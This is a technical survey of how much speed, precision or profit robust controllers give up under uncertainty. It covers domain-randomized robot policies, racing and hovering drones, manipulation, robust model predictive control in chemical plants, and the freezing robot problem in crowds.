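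Xiao and colleagues found that a policy that already estimates its speed and surroundings can improve further. They first train an ideal policy for the A1 without randomization, along with a model that predicts the robot's next sensor readings. Then they train a robust policy under randomized conditions. At every step, the robust policy receives the ideal policy's action and the sensor readings predicted to follow, which show what an undisturbed gait would look like. The method reduces the prediction's influence when the prediction is uncertain.

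The table shows squared errors in linear velocity over 1,000 simulated trials.

| Terrain | Estimating policy | With the ideal gait as a guide |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth slopes | 0.170 | 0.120 |
| Rough slopes | 0.387 | 0.162 |
| Stairs | 2.371 | 0.992 |

On rough slopes and stairs, the squared error fell by 58%, so the root mean square error fell by about 35%. On a fourth terrain, with discrete obstacles, the published error fell from 1.955 to 0.120. That result is doubtful because the guided policy's linear and angular errors are both identical to those on smooth slopes, which suggests a copying mistake.

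The guided policy also stayed upright more often under heavy payloads and strong pushes, so at least part of the original policy's error wasn't needed to prevent falls. The experiment can't show how much accuracy speed estimation itself recovers, since both policies estimate their conditions.

Answering that would require training the same robot with and without the estimator, then raising each version's commanded speed until both fall equally often. The version that walks faster at that fall rate has the better policy. Comparing speeds alone can mislead because falls also take time. Suppose a robot must walk 100 metres, and recovering from a fall takes five minutes. A policy that walks at 0.8 m/s needs 125 seconds, and one that walks at 0.6 m/s needs 167. The slower policy saves time on average if it prevents a fall in more than 14% of trips.

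Engineers can also reduce the uncertainty before training. ASAP (2025) learns a correction from real data instead of widening the range, so the policy trains on dynamics closer to the real robot's. Cha and colleagues note that such corrections often need extensive hardware data, and sometimes need sensors the robot lacks or a policy that already partly works. For tasks that need speed or precision, *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* recommends measuring the important dynamics as accurately as is practical, randomizing only around the remaining uncertainty, and testing the policy both on the nominal robot and under conditions absent from training.

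## What speed and precision do robust drones, robot arms and robot hands give up?

In *One Net to Rule Them All*, Ferede, Blaha and colleagues (2025) measured how much time racing drones lose when their policies are trained on wider ranges of physical conditions. They flew a 3-inch and a 5-inch quadcopter around a figure-eight track with seven gates, each 1.5 metres square. The 3-inch drone has about half the thrust-to-weight ratio of the 5-inch one.

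The researchers measured parameters such as thrust and drag for each drone, then trained four policies per drone in simulation. One policy trained only on the measured values, and the other three trained on values that varied from them by up to 10%, 20% or 30%. A fifth, "general" policy trained on ranges wide enough to include both drones. The table shows the average number of gates passed in 12 seconds, over 1,000 flights in simulation and three in reality. The simulated drones had exactly the measured parameters, so the simulated columns give the nominal loss directly.

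| Policy | 3-inch, simulated (crashes) | 3-inch, real | 5-inch, simulated (crashes) | 5-inch, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No randomization | 46 (0.6%) | 6 | 59 (2.0%) | 10 |
| 10% | 46 (0.3%) | 39 | 55 (1.5%) | 46 |
| 20% | 43 (0.0%) | 35 | 58 (0.3%) | 48 |
| 30% | 41 (0.0%) | 37 | 49 (0.1%) | 42 |
| General | 40 (5.4%) | 31 | 52 (1.2%) | 46 |

In simulation, 30% randomization lowers the number of gates passed by 11% on the small drone and 17% on the large one. But on the real drones, the policy without randomization soon missed the gates in every flight. On the 5-inch drone, 10% randomization loses 4 gates when the model is right and gains about 36 when it is wrong. Randomization therefore raises the average number of gates passed if the model is wrong in more than about 10% of flights, and it was wrong in all of these tests.

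Increasing randomization from 20% to 30% slowed the real 5-inch drone, which passed 14% fewer gates. The 3-inch drone passed slightly more gates at 30% than at 20%, but such comparisons are uncertain with only one policy per setting. Battery charge made little difference to the randomized policies. Each policy's gate count varied by at most one across three flights, one each with a full, a partly drained and a nearly empty battery.

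A lap with the real 5-inch drone took about 2.0 seconds at 20% randomization and 2.3 seconds at 30%. Ferede and colleagues give no lap time for each level of randomization, so these are estimates from gate counts, based on about eight gate passages per lap. That figure comes from simulation, where their fastest policy passed 60 gates in 12 seconds and the fastest lap took 1.6 seconds. The fastest real lap took 1.9 seconds.

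Even the fastest policies were far from optimal. In a separate calculation that ignored drag, the 5-inch drone could finish a lap in 1.07 seconds, or 1.53 seconds if it had to pass through the centre of every gate. Ferede and colleagues attribute most of the gap to the policies staying far from the gates' edges. Because routes differed, a higher average speed did not always mean more gates passed. On the real 5-inch drone, the 10% policy flew faster than the 20% policy (8.7 against 8.1 metres per second) but passed fewer gates because it took a longer path.

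The general policy passed 5% fewer gates than the best specialised policy on the real 5-inch drone and 20% fewer on the 3-inch one. But it could fly both, whereas in simulation the specialised policies crashed almost every time on the drone they weren't trained for. Giving the general policy its past states and actions, or the drone's true parameters, did not clearly help. This is surprising, because access to the parameters had raised average return for most of the simulated walking robots. Ferede and colleagues suggest that longer training or better tuning might have changed the result.

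### Speed and reliability in competition

In April 2025, a team from the same laboratory won an autonomous drone race in Abu Dhabi and then beat three human world champions in a knockout tournament. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes the policies the team used. The course was two laps through 11 gates, and the drone had to navigate with one camera and motion sensors. Each policy is named for its fastest time in real flight, in whole seconds, from M16 (16.56 seconds) to M23.

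M23 was the most reliable, completing 38 of 43 flights, and the team attributes most of the failures to development or hardware problems. M19 trained with nearly the same randomization ranges, 50% for most parameters, but was about four seconds faster, so wider randomization doesn't explain M23's slowness. The two policies' rewards differed, including a maximum-speed setting of 99 for M19 and 10 for M23. Most of M23's lost time therefore probably came from rewarding slower flight.

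The value of reliability depends on the race's rules. In the main time trial, each team had 15 minutes and only its fastest time counted, so a crash wasted an attempt but didn't worsen an earlier time. In a knockout heat, a crash can mean elimination. The team used M16 in the final, where neither the drone nor its human opponent recorded a finishing time. After a crash or repair, the team flew one of its safer policies to collect images for recalibrating the camera.

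The randomization was useful even on the fastest lap. The forces and motor speeds the team measured differed substantially from the nominal model, sometimes by more than 30%. The simulator predicted real lap times well but not crash rates, because it left out errors in the drone's vision. The crash rates in Ferede and colleagues' simulations may also be too low for a drone that navigates by camera, since their real drones received their positions from an external tracking system.

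Other racing teams have used much narrower randomization ranges. *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) varies thrust, drag and inertia by 10% and mass by 5%, and its policies also worked on physical drones without further training. The team had accurate models of its drones, so it had less uncertainty to cover. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning for Quadrotor Racing with Random Obstacles*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) combined randomization with training in stages of difficulty, and reported faster laps and higher success rates than earlier methods. Because they changed both at once, the result doesn't show how randomization affected speed.

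### Precision when hovering

Robustness can make a hovering drone less precise rather than slower. In *How to Model Your Crazyflie Brushless*, Gräfe, Scherer and colleagues (2026) trained policies for a 44-gram quadcopter and measured how far it hovered from its target. Their standard training varied the mass by 10%, and the thrust, inertia and motor response by 20%. They then scaled all these ranges down or up together.

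| Controller | Average distance from target |
|---|---|
| No randomization | 285 mm |
| Half the standard ranges | 100 mm |
| Standard ranges | 43 mm |
| One and a half times the standard ranges | 71 mm |
| Built-in PID controller | 28 mm |

Without enough randomization, the drone flew stably but mostly at the wrong height. Gräfe and colleagues suspect that small errors in the modelled mass and thrust caused this. Too much randomization raised the error from 43 to 71 millimetres and made the motor commands almost three times as variable. The conventional PID controller, which adjusts its commands based on present and accumulated errors, was more precise than any learned policy.

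This loss of precision barely changes the training reward. The reward's position term falls by 0.1 points for every metre of error, so the extra 28 millimetres lowers it by about 0.003 points per step, out of a possible total of 1.37. A failure such as spinning out of control loses 300 points. As with TOCABI's walking speed, avoiding failures affects the reward far more than removing the last few centimetres of error. Gräfe and colleagues didn't adjust the reward for each level of randomization and note that doing so might improve the results.

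### Pushing and turning objects

Early experiments with arms and hands showed that randomizing the simulation during training could produce policies that worked on hardware, but this often took a lot of computing. In *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017) trained an arm to push a puck to a target. They randomized 95 parameters, including the masses of the arm's parts, the puck's friction, the height of the table and the time between commands. The policy had memory, so it could infer some of these conditions from how the arm and puck moved. It performed about as well on the real robot as in simulation. This shows that the policy transferred, but doesn't measure how much performance it lost under nominal conditions because of the randomization.

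According to *Self-Adapting Recurrent Models for Object Pushing from Learning in Simulation* (2020), Peng and colleagues' policy needed about 8 hours of exploration on 100 processor cores, or 800 core-hours. The paper's own method generated its training data in 2 hours on an 8-core laptop, or 16 core-hours. Robustness therefore did not require most of the earlier policy's computing, which went into a particular way of learning to push.

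OpenAI used far more simulated experience to train a five-fingered hand to turn a block to a series of target orientations. In *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation*, Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues (2018) varied masses by 50%, friction by 30% and the size of the object by 5%, and added delays, noise and small random forces. Their simulations ran on 6,144 processor cores and produced about two years of experience per hour, eight times as much as the humanoid TOCABI received in its entire training. Randomization accounts for only part of this, because a hand with 24 joints is hard to control even in a simulation that never varies. A long training run also happens only once, while a slow policy loses time whenever a robot uses it.

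Andrychowicz and colleagues also withheld the readings of the hand's touch and joint sensors from the policy, because the sensors' errors would have been hard to simulate. In *Closing the Reality Gap* (2026), a policy that used touch readings completed an average of 25.1 rotations in a row on a real hand, taking 3.36 seconds for each. The average fell to 13.2 without readings of contact force and to 12.2 without the estimated centre of contact. Leaving out sensors that are hard to simulate can therefore protect a policy from misleading readings but lower its performance considerably.

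In *Real-World Deployment of Massively Parallel Sampling-Based MPC for Contact-Rich Manipulation* (2026), a robot pushes a T-shaped block into position. Five times a second, a randomized controller simulates 160 candidate motions in each of eight different versions of the world. A nominal controller could run all 1,280 simulations in one version and so search more thoroughly. The randomized controllers still placed the block more accurately on hardware, because slight misalignment of the robot caused the nominal controller to accumulate errors.

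Varying the distance at which contact begins helped the controller identify which simulated version matched reality, but varying mass and friction gave it no stable indication. Simulations with heavy blocks could look accurate merely because the blocks moved less.

*AffordSim* (2026) measured how success varied with the width of randomization on a simpler task, picking up a banana and placing it on a plate. Four learned policies each made ten real attempts per setting, and the starting position always varied within a 10-centimetre window. The table combines their results.

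| Range of positions in training | Demonstrations | Successes in 40 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 300 | 2 |
| 10 cm | 300 | 7 |
| 15 cm | 675 | 10 |
| 20 cm | 1,200 | 12 |
| 30 cm | 2,700 | 11 |

Training beyond the range used in the tests seems to have helped up to 20 centimetres. At 30 centimetres, the policies did no better, although they had more than twice as many demonstrations. The difference of one success is too small to show a loss of performance, but the extra data is a definite drawback. *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation* (2026) likewise found no loss from adding more kinds of variation. Its policies succeeded most often, in simulation and on a real robot, when training varied the background, lighting, clutter, table height and camera position together.

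### Paying for safety without losing success

Domain randomization can also hide a safety problem, because a policy may respect a limit on average in simulation and exceed it on the real robot. As, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *SPiDR*, reduce this risk by making uncertain situations look more dangerous during training. At each step, the method predicts the next state in several versions of the simulator and measures how much the predictions disagree. It adds this disagreement v to the ordinary safety cost c:

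$$\tilde{c}(s,a) = c(s,a) + \lambda\, v(s,a)$$

The policy maximises its average return while keeping the total of these increased costs within a set limit. If the simulators' predictions differ on whether a movement will make a robot stumble, for instance, the limit discourages that movement even if no simulated robot has yet fallen.

As and colleagues tested SPiDR on a remote-controlled race car and a four-legged Unitree Go1. SPiDR stayed within the safety limit on both robots. Policies trained with domain randomization greatly exceeded the limit, although they had been trained with it and had respected it in simulation. On the car, SPiDR drove more slowly than the domain-randomized policy, which often overshot the target, and earned more reward. On the Go1, both methods lost a similar amount of performance between simulation and hardware.

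The penalty can still lower return. When As and colleagues varied the penalty's weight, λ, on a simulated cartpole, a weight of 0.6 kept the policy within its limit in every condition but gave up some return. A policy may avoid a high-return situation that is safe in reality if the simulators disagree about it. Widening domain randomization instead didn't keep the policy within its limit on the simulated car, even when a throttle parameter's range was widened from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9.

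In Chen and colleagues' drawer task, described earlier, SPiDR matched domain randomization's 99.6% success rate. SPiDR also stayed within the joint-limit budget in 84% of episodes, while domain randomization never did. An episode counted as a success if the arm opened the drawer by more than 30 centimetres. The 14 test conditions included slippery handles, heavier cabinets and delays of up to 67 milliseconds, all outside the training ranges.

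The safety comparison is less fair than the success comparison. Chen and colleagues list a cost budget among SPiDR's settings but none for domain randomization, so domain randomization was apparently not trained to protect the joints. With the same budget, it might have done better than 0%, although As and colleagues' results suggest it could still have exceeded the limit often.

SPiDR could take longer to open the drawer without lowering its success rate. Each episode lasts up to eight seconds, and a drawer opened in two seconds counts the same as one opened in seven. SPiDR also needs more computation. Both methods trained on about 157 million interactions, but SPiDR also simulated eight alternative outcomes for each one, or about 1.26 billion extra steps. Graphics processors can run these in parallel, so the extra time may be small. In one of As and colleagues' experiments, training took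 33 minutes with SPiDR and 30 without it.

### Why racing shows the loss most clearly

A racing drone uses nearly all the force its motors can produce, so any reserve for weaker motors slows it down. In a curve of radius r, a drone that can accelerate sideways at a can fly no faster than

$$v = \sqrt{a\,r}$$

If the available acceleration may be a fraction p lower than expected, a drone must plan to fly at √(1 − p) times its original speed to stay on the same curve. With uncertainties of 10%, 20% and 30%, it flies about 5%, 11% and 16% slower.

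In simulation, Ferede and colleagues' 5-inch drone lost 7%, 12% and 29% of its average speed, and their 3-inch drone lost 4%, 14% and 22%. The simple calculation fits these results well up to 20%. At 30% the drones slowed more than it predicts, perhaps because several parameters can be unfavourable at once, or because 100 million training steps were too few for such varied conditions.

This also suggests where better measurements would gain the most speed. When Bahnam and colleagues retrained M17 to produce M16, they narrowed the range for thrust from 40% to 15% and the range for maximum motor speed from 33% to 15%, while most other ranges stayed at 40% or more. M16 finished its knockout heat 0.6 seconds faster than M17 had finished an earlier one. The reward also changed, so the narrower ranges may explain only part of the gain.

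The drawer task has far more slack, because an arm can hold back some of its strength, move gently and still succeed if it opens the drawer within eight seconds. Shortening that limit until success rates fall would show whether protecting the joints with SPiDR slows the arm.

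## What does a robust predictive controller cost a chemical plant?

Like a racing drone, a chemical plant often performs best at its operating limits. A hotter reactor, for example, may turn more raw material into product, but above a certain temperature it becomes unsafe. If profit is still rising at that limit, the limit is the most profitable safe temperature. Plants that pursue an economic objective therefore often operate at the boundary of their constraints, as Subramanian, Abdelsalam and colleagues (2022) note in *On the Practical Design of Tube-enhanced Multi-stage Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*.

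A robust predictive controller keeps a back-off from each limit, so that disturbances don't push the plant over it. For a small back-off b, the plant gives up roughly

$$\text{lost profit} \approx \lambda\, b$$

where λ is the extra profit it would earn if the limit were one unit looser. At a constraint, even the first degree of back-off loses money.

### The price of one kelvin

*Robust economic model predictive control with zone tracking* (Decardi-Nelson and Liu, 2021) simulates a cooled tank with 100 litres of liquid flowing through it every minute. Substance A enters at 1 mole per litre and turns into product B, releasing heat. The controller should convert as much A as possible while keeping the temperature between 348 and 352 kelvin.

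Without disturbances, the best steady temperature is 352.0 K, which leaves 0.465 moles of A per litre unconverted. The robust controller's target was 350.97 K, which leaves 0.483. This back-off of 1.03 K lowers output from 53.5 to 51.7 moles of B per minute, or 3.4%. If the plant earned 10 cents per mole, it would lose about $11 an hour, or $95,000 in a year of continuous operation. Better temperature control that halved the necessary back-off would recover about half of this loss.

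Decardi-Nelson and Liu then let the concentration of the feed vary by up to 10% and its temperature by up to 2 K. They scored each controller by the unconverted A plus a penalty for leaving the temperature range, so lower is better. The controller that aimed for the limit averaged 0.530, and the robust one 0.482. The protection benefit is therefore 0.048 and the nominal loss 0.018, so backing off from the limit improves the average score overall if such disturbances are present more than 27% of the time.

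That figure depends heavily on the penalty for exceeding the temperature limit. Exceeding it by a tenth of a kelvin adds a penalty of 0.1 to that step, more than five times the per-step loss from the back-off. If brief overheating does little harm, a plant has much less reason to keep the back-off.

A setting called the risk factor determines how cautious the controller is. The algorithm divides the permitted temperatures and concentrations into small cells and keeps those in which the cost can stay below the risk factor under any disturbance in the next step. It then finds the largest region of these cells in which the controller can always hold the reactor. A higher risk factor gives a larger region, with more room to operate near the limit. In the simulations, the average cost under disturbances generally fell as the risk factor rose to 35, then increased because the reactor kept leaving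 its temperature range.

### From a fixed margin to a scenario tree

The simplest robust controller plans with an ordinary model and a tighter limit, such as 351 K instead of 352 K. Engineers can choose this fixed back-off by rule of thumb or by simulation. Bradford, Imsland and colleagues (2021), in *Hybrid Gaussian Process Modeling Applied to Economic Stochastic Model Predictive Control*, used simulation for a bioreactor in which microalgae produce biodiesel. They assumed that nobody knows exactly how light affects the algae's growth, and proceeded as follows:

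1. Generate 1,000 growth curves that are consistent with the available measurements.
2. Simulate the controller with each curve and record how far the constrained quantities, such as the nitrate level, stray from the plan.
3. Set an initial back-off for each constraint and each time step from these deviations.
4. Scale all the back-offs together until the probability of a batch without violations is at least 90%, with 99% confidence.

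Without the back-offs, the controller violated the constraints.

Min-max control includes the uncertainty in the plan itself. The earliest version, from 1987, looks for a single sequence of inputs u that satisfies the constraints under every disturbance w in the uncertainty set and has the lowest worst-case cost:

$$\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{N-1}} \; \max_{w \in \mathcal{W}} \; \sum_{k=0}^{N-1} \ell(x_k, u_k)$$

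Here x is the state of the plant and ℓ is the cost of one step. The method doesn't account for the controller measuring the plant again and adjusting its inputs. Suppose disturbances can shift a reactor's temperature by up to 1 K per hour and the plan covers five hours. With a fixed sequence of inputs, the shifts can add up to 5 K, so the plan has to end 5 K below the limit. In practice, the controller could start cooling after the first hour.

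Control engineers call this ability to react recourse. The operators of Schwientek and colleagues' distillation column had it too.

Tube MPC builds a simple form of recourse into the plan. It calculates a nominal path z with inputs v, and corrects the inputs in proportion to the plant's deviation from that path:

$$u = v + K(x - z)$$

The corrections keep the plant inside a tube around the path, and the controller chooses a path whose whole tube lies within the limits. If the corrections remove half of any deviation each hour, the reactor in the example stays within 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2 K of its path, so a back-off of 2 K is enough, instead of 5 K. The calculation is only slightly harder than for a nominal controller, but Subramanian and colleagues warn that large uncertainties can still make the plan too cautious.

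Scenario-tree MPC, or multi-stage MPC, plans a different response to each possible development. The tree might have branches for a slow, a normal and a fast reaction. All branches share the first input, because it isn't yet known which one the plant will follow, but later inputs can differ. Every branch has to satisfy the constraints, but the controller minimises the weighted average of the branches' objectives, not the objective of the worst branch. It can therefore keep the plant within its limits without also sacrificing average profit to improve the least profitable scenario.

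The drawback is the size of the tree. Two uncertain quantities with three possible values each give nine branches per step, and 59,049 scenarios after five steps. Engineers often let the tree branch only in the first step and keep the uncertain values constant after that, which leaves nine scenarios. This simplification loses the formal guarantee, but Subramanian and colleagues cite work by Lucia and colleagues from 2013 and 2014 as showing that it often works in practice.

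Subramanian and colleagues combine the two approaches. Their controller puts only the most important uncertainties into a tree, and a second controller handles the rest by tracking the planned path. They illustrated the design on an industrial polymerization process. *Multi-stage model predictive control for slug flow crystallizers using uncertainty-aware surrogate models* (2025) instead branches the tree only over quantities that have limits, using the uncertainty that a learned model predicts for them.

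### How much recourse saves

*Robust Model Predictive Control Exploiting Monotonicity Properties* (Heinlein, Subramanian and Lucia, 2025) measures the value of recourse in simulated chains of one, three and five reactors. Two raw materials form a product, and a side reaction forms an unwanted by-product. The reaction rates and the heat released are uncertain by ±30%.

For each future hour, their controller calculates a box that contains every state the reactors could reach. The version without recourse plans one set of inputs for the whole box. The version with recourse cuts the box into 4 to 32 pieces and plans separate inputs for each. It then encloses the results in a new box before moving to the next hour. This keeps the number of pieces constant, but the new box can include unreachable states, which makes the plan more cautious than necessary.

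The table gives the average cost over 50 random scenarios, as a percentage of the cost for a controller that knew the true parameters. It also gives the computing time per step, without and with recourse.

| Reactors | Cost without recourse | Cost with recourse | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 149% | 129% | 1.7 s / 36 s |
| Three | 161% | 114% | 16 s / 111 s |
| Five | 142% | 122% | 43 s / 72 s |

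Recourse, which lets the plan account for the controller's later reactions, removed 41% of the extra cost with one reactor, 77% with three and 48% with five. At least that much of the extra cost was unnecessary for protection and came from planning as if the controller could never react. The longer computing times hardly matter because the controller acts only once an hour.

These percentages express cost relative to that of a controller that knew the true parameters in every scenario. The cost is a sum of squared distances from several targets, including the highest possible product concentration and the maximum feed rate, so a cost of 149% doesn't mean that the plant earns 49% less. The percentages also aren't nominal losses, because some of the remaining gap is due to missing information, which would handicap a nominal controller too.

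Heinlein and colleagues also ran a nominal controller on the five-reactor chain, with the uncertain parameters at their largest absolute values. It exceeded the temperature limits, while both robust versions stayed within them.

### Choosing a safer set point

Many plants use two layers of control. The upper layer calculates the most profitable set points (target values for quantities such as temperature), and simple controllers in the lower layer adjust the plant to meet them. *ARRTOC* (Ahmed, del Rio-Chanona and Mercangöz, 2023) leaves the lower controllers unchanged and chooses set points that remain profitable when those controllers miss them.

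The test case was a simulated bioreactor, in which microorganisms grow on a nutrient solution that flows through continuously. Faster flow raises output up to a point, but if the flow is too fast, the organisms leave the tank faster than they can multiply. Restarting after such a wash-out can take days to weeks.

The controller usually kept the concentration of organisms, x, within 1 kg/m³ of its set point. ARRTOC therefore chose the set point with the highest productivity Q at the worst concentration in that range:

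$$\max_{x} \; \min_{|\Delta| \le 1} \; Q(x + \Delta)$$

The rule of thumb was to subtract the full 1 kg/m³ from the nominal optimum. Ahmed and colleagues ran ten simulations for each set point, with a fluctuating nutrient supply. In the table, productivity is the steady output without fluctuations, in kilograms per cubic metre per hour. The figure for the rule of thumb comes from the model's equations.

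| Choice of set point | Concentration | Productivity | Runs with wash-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal optimum | 9.0 kg/m³ | 4.1 | 10 of 10 |
| ARRTOC | 8.5 kg/m³ | 4.0 | 0 of 10 |
| Rule of thumb | 8.0 kg/m³ | 3.8 | 0 of 10 |

ARRTOC's set point reduces steady productivity by less than 3%. If a wash-out reduces output to zero, the safer set point is worthwhile when it prevents wash-outs that would otherwise take up about 3% of operating time. In the simulations with fluctuations, ARRTOC's set point also gave 10% more output than the rule of thumb, which was no safer in these runs.

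This optimum is at a peak in the productivity curve rather than on a constraint, so a small back-off loses little productivity. Backing off by half a kilogram loses about 0.11 units, and backing off by another half kilogram loses about 0.17 more.

The cause of the failures at 9.0 is not entirely clear. In the model, a lower concentration corresponds to faster flow, so lowering the set point brings the steady flow closer to the rate at which wash-out begins. The nominal set point may have failed partly because it was sometimes unreachable. The nutrient supply averaged 20 kg/m³ with a standard deviation of 2, and at 18 kg/m³ the organisms can't exceed a steady concentration of 9.0 at any flow rate.

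Ahmed and colleagues' other process, an evaporator, has its nominal optimum where three constraints meet. Without disturbances, the plant would earn $89.03 per second at that optimum and $58.08, or 35% less, at ARRTOC's set point for the least robust of seven controller tunings. With a fluctuating feed, the nominal set point earned $23.01 per second and ARRTOC's earned $49.55. The safer set point would break even if the feed fluctuated about 54% of the time.

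The standard deviation of the simulated feed's flow rate was 80% of the mean. Ahmed and colleagues counted profit as zero whenever the plant violated a constraint, which happened nearly 70% of the time at the nominal set point. A plant that could sell slightly off-specification product at a discount would gain less from the safer set point. With ARRTOC's set points, violations still occurred about 10% of the time across the seven tunings.

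### Reducing the uncertainty instead

Better control or better information can reduce the back-off a plant needs. With the best of the seven tunings, the evaporator would earn $79.61 per second at ARRTOC's set point, 11% below the nominal optimum. The lower controllers therefore caused about two thirds of the 35% loss, and tuning them could remove that part.

When Bradford and colleagues increased the number of measurements behind their bioreactor's growth model from 30 to 50, their score, which mainly reflects the biodiesel concentration at the end of the batch, rose by almost 40% on average. The back-offs shrank because the model was less uncertain, but this explains only part of the gain, since the more accurate model also led to better decisions.

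Degner, Soloperto and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Economic Model Predictive Control*, simulated a reactor whose two reaction-rate parameters were known to within 1.5%. Their controller started with inaccurate estimates of these parameters and later began to correct them by comparing its predictions with what happened. Its average yield then rose nearly to that of a controller with the true values. Throughout, it kept a tube wide enough for every possible parameter value, so the yield it recovered had been lost to planning with inaccurate estimates and not to the tube.

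Degner and colleagues' controller uses the worst case only to keep the plant within its limits, and optimises yield using its best current estimate. Some robust controllers also optimise performance for the worst case, which can make operation too conservative.

### Margins that put targets out of reach

A back-off can also prevent a plant from meeting its production targets. Gracia, Krupa and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial-reference tracking MPC with probabilistically validated performance on industrial embedded systems*, tested this with a real industrial controller, a Siemens S7-1500, connected to a simulated reactor. The controller had to follow changing targets for a chemical's concentration and production rate. It also had to keep the reactor's temperature at or below 117 °C, the concentration at or above 0.72 moles per litre and production at or above 155 moles per hour.

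Each setting had 1,156 runs, each covering about two hours of operation. The back-offs in the table apply to temperature, concentration and production, in that order. The last column gives a weighted sum of squared violations for the fifth-worst run.

| Back-off | Runs without violations | Violation score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.9% | 6.68 |
| 0 °C, 0 mol/l, 10 mol/h | 98.1% | 1.43 |
| 1.5 °C, 0.08 mol/l, 20 mol/h | 99.5% | 0.0045 |
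| 3 °C, 0.08 mol/l, 20 mol/h | 99.8% | 0 |

Gracia and colleagues chose the third setting. It increased the share of runs without violations by only 2.6 percentage points, but it made the remaining violations far less severe.

In return, the reactor often settled away from targets it could have reached without the back-off. The researchers drew target concentrations at random between 0.73 and 1.094 moles per litre, and target production rates between 155 and 301 moles per hour. Raising the two lower limits to 0.80 and 175 excludes about 30% of these combinations, although the reactor could not have reached some of the excluded ones anyway.

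The back-off does little harm if customers accept any concentration above 0.80, but if the most profitable grade has a concentration of 0.75, the plant can no longer make it. The second setting in the table might suit such a plant better, because it keeps the original concentration limit and still removes more than a third of the runs with violations.

### What do plants use?

All the reactors described so far were simulated, including the one connected to Gracia and colleagues' industrial controller. Their losses depend on the disturbances and penalties the researchers chose, so a real plant could lose more or less.

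Papers on robust MPC also give little information about how many plants use it. Ahmed and colleagues write that bioreactor operators often rely on rule-of-thumb margins because more robust algorithms would complicate already intricate control systems. They also describe simulation studies and tests during deployment as common ways to check how well a controller handles disturbances. Gracia and colleagues report that programmable logic controllers, the rugged computers that run much industrial equipment, mostly execute simple rules such as PID. These accounts suggest that hand-set margins remain common, though they are researchers' descriptions of their field and not counts of plants.

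Limited computing power is no longer a good reason to avoid predictive control on a small process. Gracia and colleagues' controller took at most 1.98 seconds of each 75-second interval to calculate and communicate the next input, and it used 3% of the device's memory. However, it was a linear controller with fixed back-offs, which needs far less computation than one that uses a large scenario tree.

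Building the model is probably a bigger obstacle. Bradford and colleagues cite an estimate that modeling can take up to 80% of the work of installing MPC. A robust controller also needs a realistic uncertainty set, and Subramanian and colleagues note that the assumptions behind formal guarantees are very hard to check in practice.

A plant with a nominal controller can still give up profit for robustness. According to Degner and colleagues, most MPC installations don't optimise profit directly but hold the plant at a set point supposed to be optimal. If an engineer has moved that set point away from a limit, the plant loses profit to this back-off, even though it doesn't appear in the controller's equations. Comparing this plant with one that uses robust MPC would understate the loss from robust control.

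For a plant that still uses PID, PID may be a better baseline than the best nominal controller. *Real-time nonlinear model predictive control framework for event-triggered switching* (2026) compares a predictive controller with PID for batch polymerization. Batches took 3.81 to 3.89 hours with the predictive controller and 4.07 to 5.56 hours with PID, depending on the disturbances. PID kept the pressure steadier under nominal conditions, but in the worst case its largest pressure deviation was 3.44 megapascals, compared with 1.24 for the predictive controller. Even if an added back-off made every predictive batch 4% longer, the slowest would still finish slightly sooner than the fastest PID batch.

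## When do robust driving and navigation controllers slow down or freeze?

A chemical plant that runs too far from its limits still makes its product, but a robot crossing a crowded room may stop completely because its planner rates every path forward as unsafe. Trautman and Krause (2010) studied this failure, known as the freezing robot problem, in *Unfreezing the robot*. A robot can freeze, and so take longer to cross, even when a safe path exists.

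### How a robot freezes

Suppose two people stand three metres apart and a robot has to pass between them. Its centre must stay at least half a metre from each person. Because the people's movements are unknown, the planner allows for each person moving in any direction at up to half a metre per second. The forbidden region around each person then has a radius of 0.5 metres now, 1 metre after one second and 1.5 metres after two, when the two regions touch. If the robot needs three seconds to reach the gap, the planner finds no path and the robot stops, even though neither person has moved.

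Replanning doesn't get the robot moving. As long as it waits, each new prediction spreads out over the next three seconds in the same way, so the gap always looks closed.

Real planners often use probabilities instead of hard limits, but the regions still grow. Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, shows this for the Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking moving objects. If Σ is the uncertainty about a person's position and speed, each further step of prediction gives

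$$\Sigma_{k+1} = A\,\Sigma_k A^{\top} + Q$$

The first term turns uncertainty about speed into uncertainty about position, and Q adds uncertainty from unpredictable changes in movement. Only new observations can shrink Σ, and none are available when predicting the future.

The robot will see both people again before it reaches the gap. A planner that ignores these later observations makes the same mistake as the reactor controllers that planned without recourse. Trautman describes a remedy by du Toit and Burdick, which keeps the predicted uncertainty as small as the sensor noise because the robot will keep observing and replanning. This works well in sparse crowds.

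### Why accurate predictions are not enough

In a dense crowd, a robot can freeze even if its planner predicts everyone's path exactly. If a group walked toward the robot shoulder to shoulder, the people would step aside for it, as they do for each other, but a planner that treats their paths as fixed has to send the robot around the whole group.

Let f_R be the robot's path and f₁ to f_n the paths of the people. With perfect predictions, the lowest cost the robot can achieve is

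$$\min_{f_R} \; c(f_R, f_1, \dots, f_n)$$

where c combines the length of the path with penalties for collisions. Another person can add a penalty but never remove one, so this minimum can't fall as the crowd grows. In a room of fixed size, the people eventually block every route. Trautman concludes that better predictions of each person can only postpone freezing to higher densities.

*Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) also distinguishes these two causes. It adds that people can block the robot's view of the landmarks it uses to find its position, so the robot may become uncertain about where it is as well as where people are going.

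Trautman's argument uses expected cost, so controllers can freeze even without a worst-case objective. Worst-case controllers should freeze sooner, because they treat every position a person could reach as occupied, even if the person is unlikely to go there. This is an inference from the mechanism, because Trautman didn't compare the two objectives.

His own solution is to predict the robot and the people together. The planner starts with separate predictions for everyone, including the robot. It then multiplies the probability of each combination of paths by a factor for every pair of agents at every moment:

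$$1 - \alpha \exp\!\left(-\frac{d^2}{2h^2}\right)$$

Here d is the distance between the two agents, h sets how much space they leave each other, and α sets how strongly they avoid contact. With α = 0.99, a combination in which two agents occupy the same spot becomes a hundred times less likely, while one that keeps them several h apart is almost unaffected. The planner looks for the most probable combination and carries out the robot's first step in it. In many of these combinations, both the people and the robot move over slightly.

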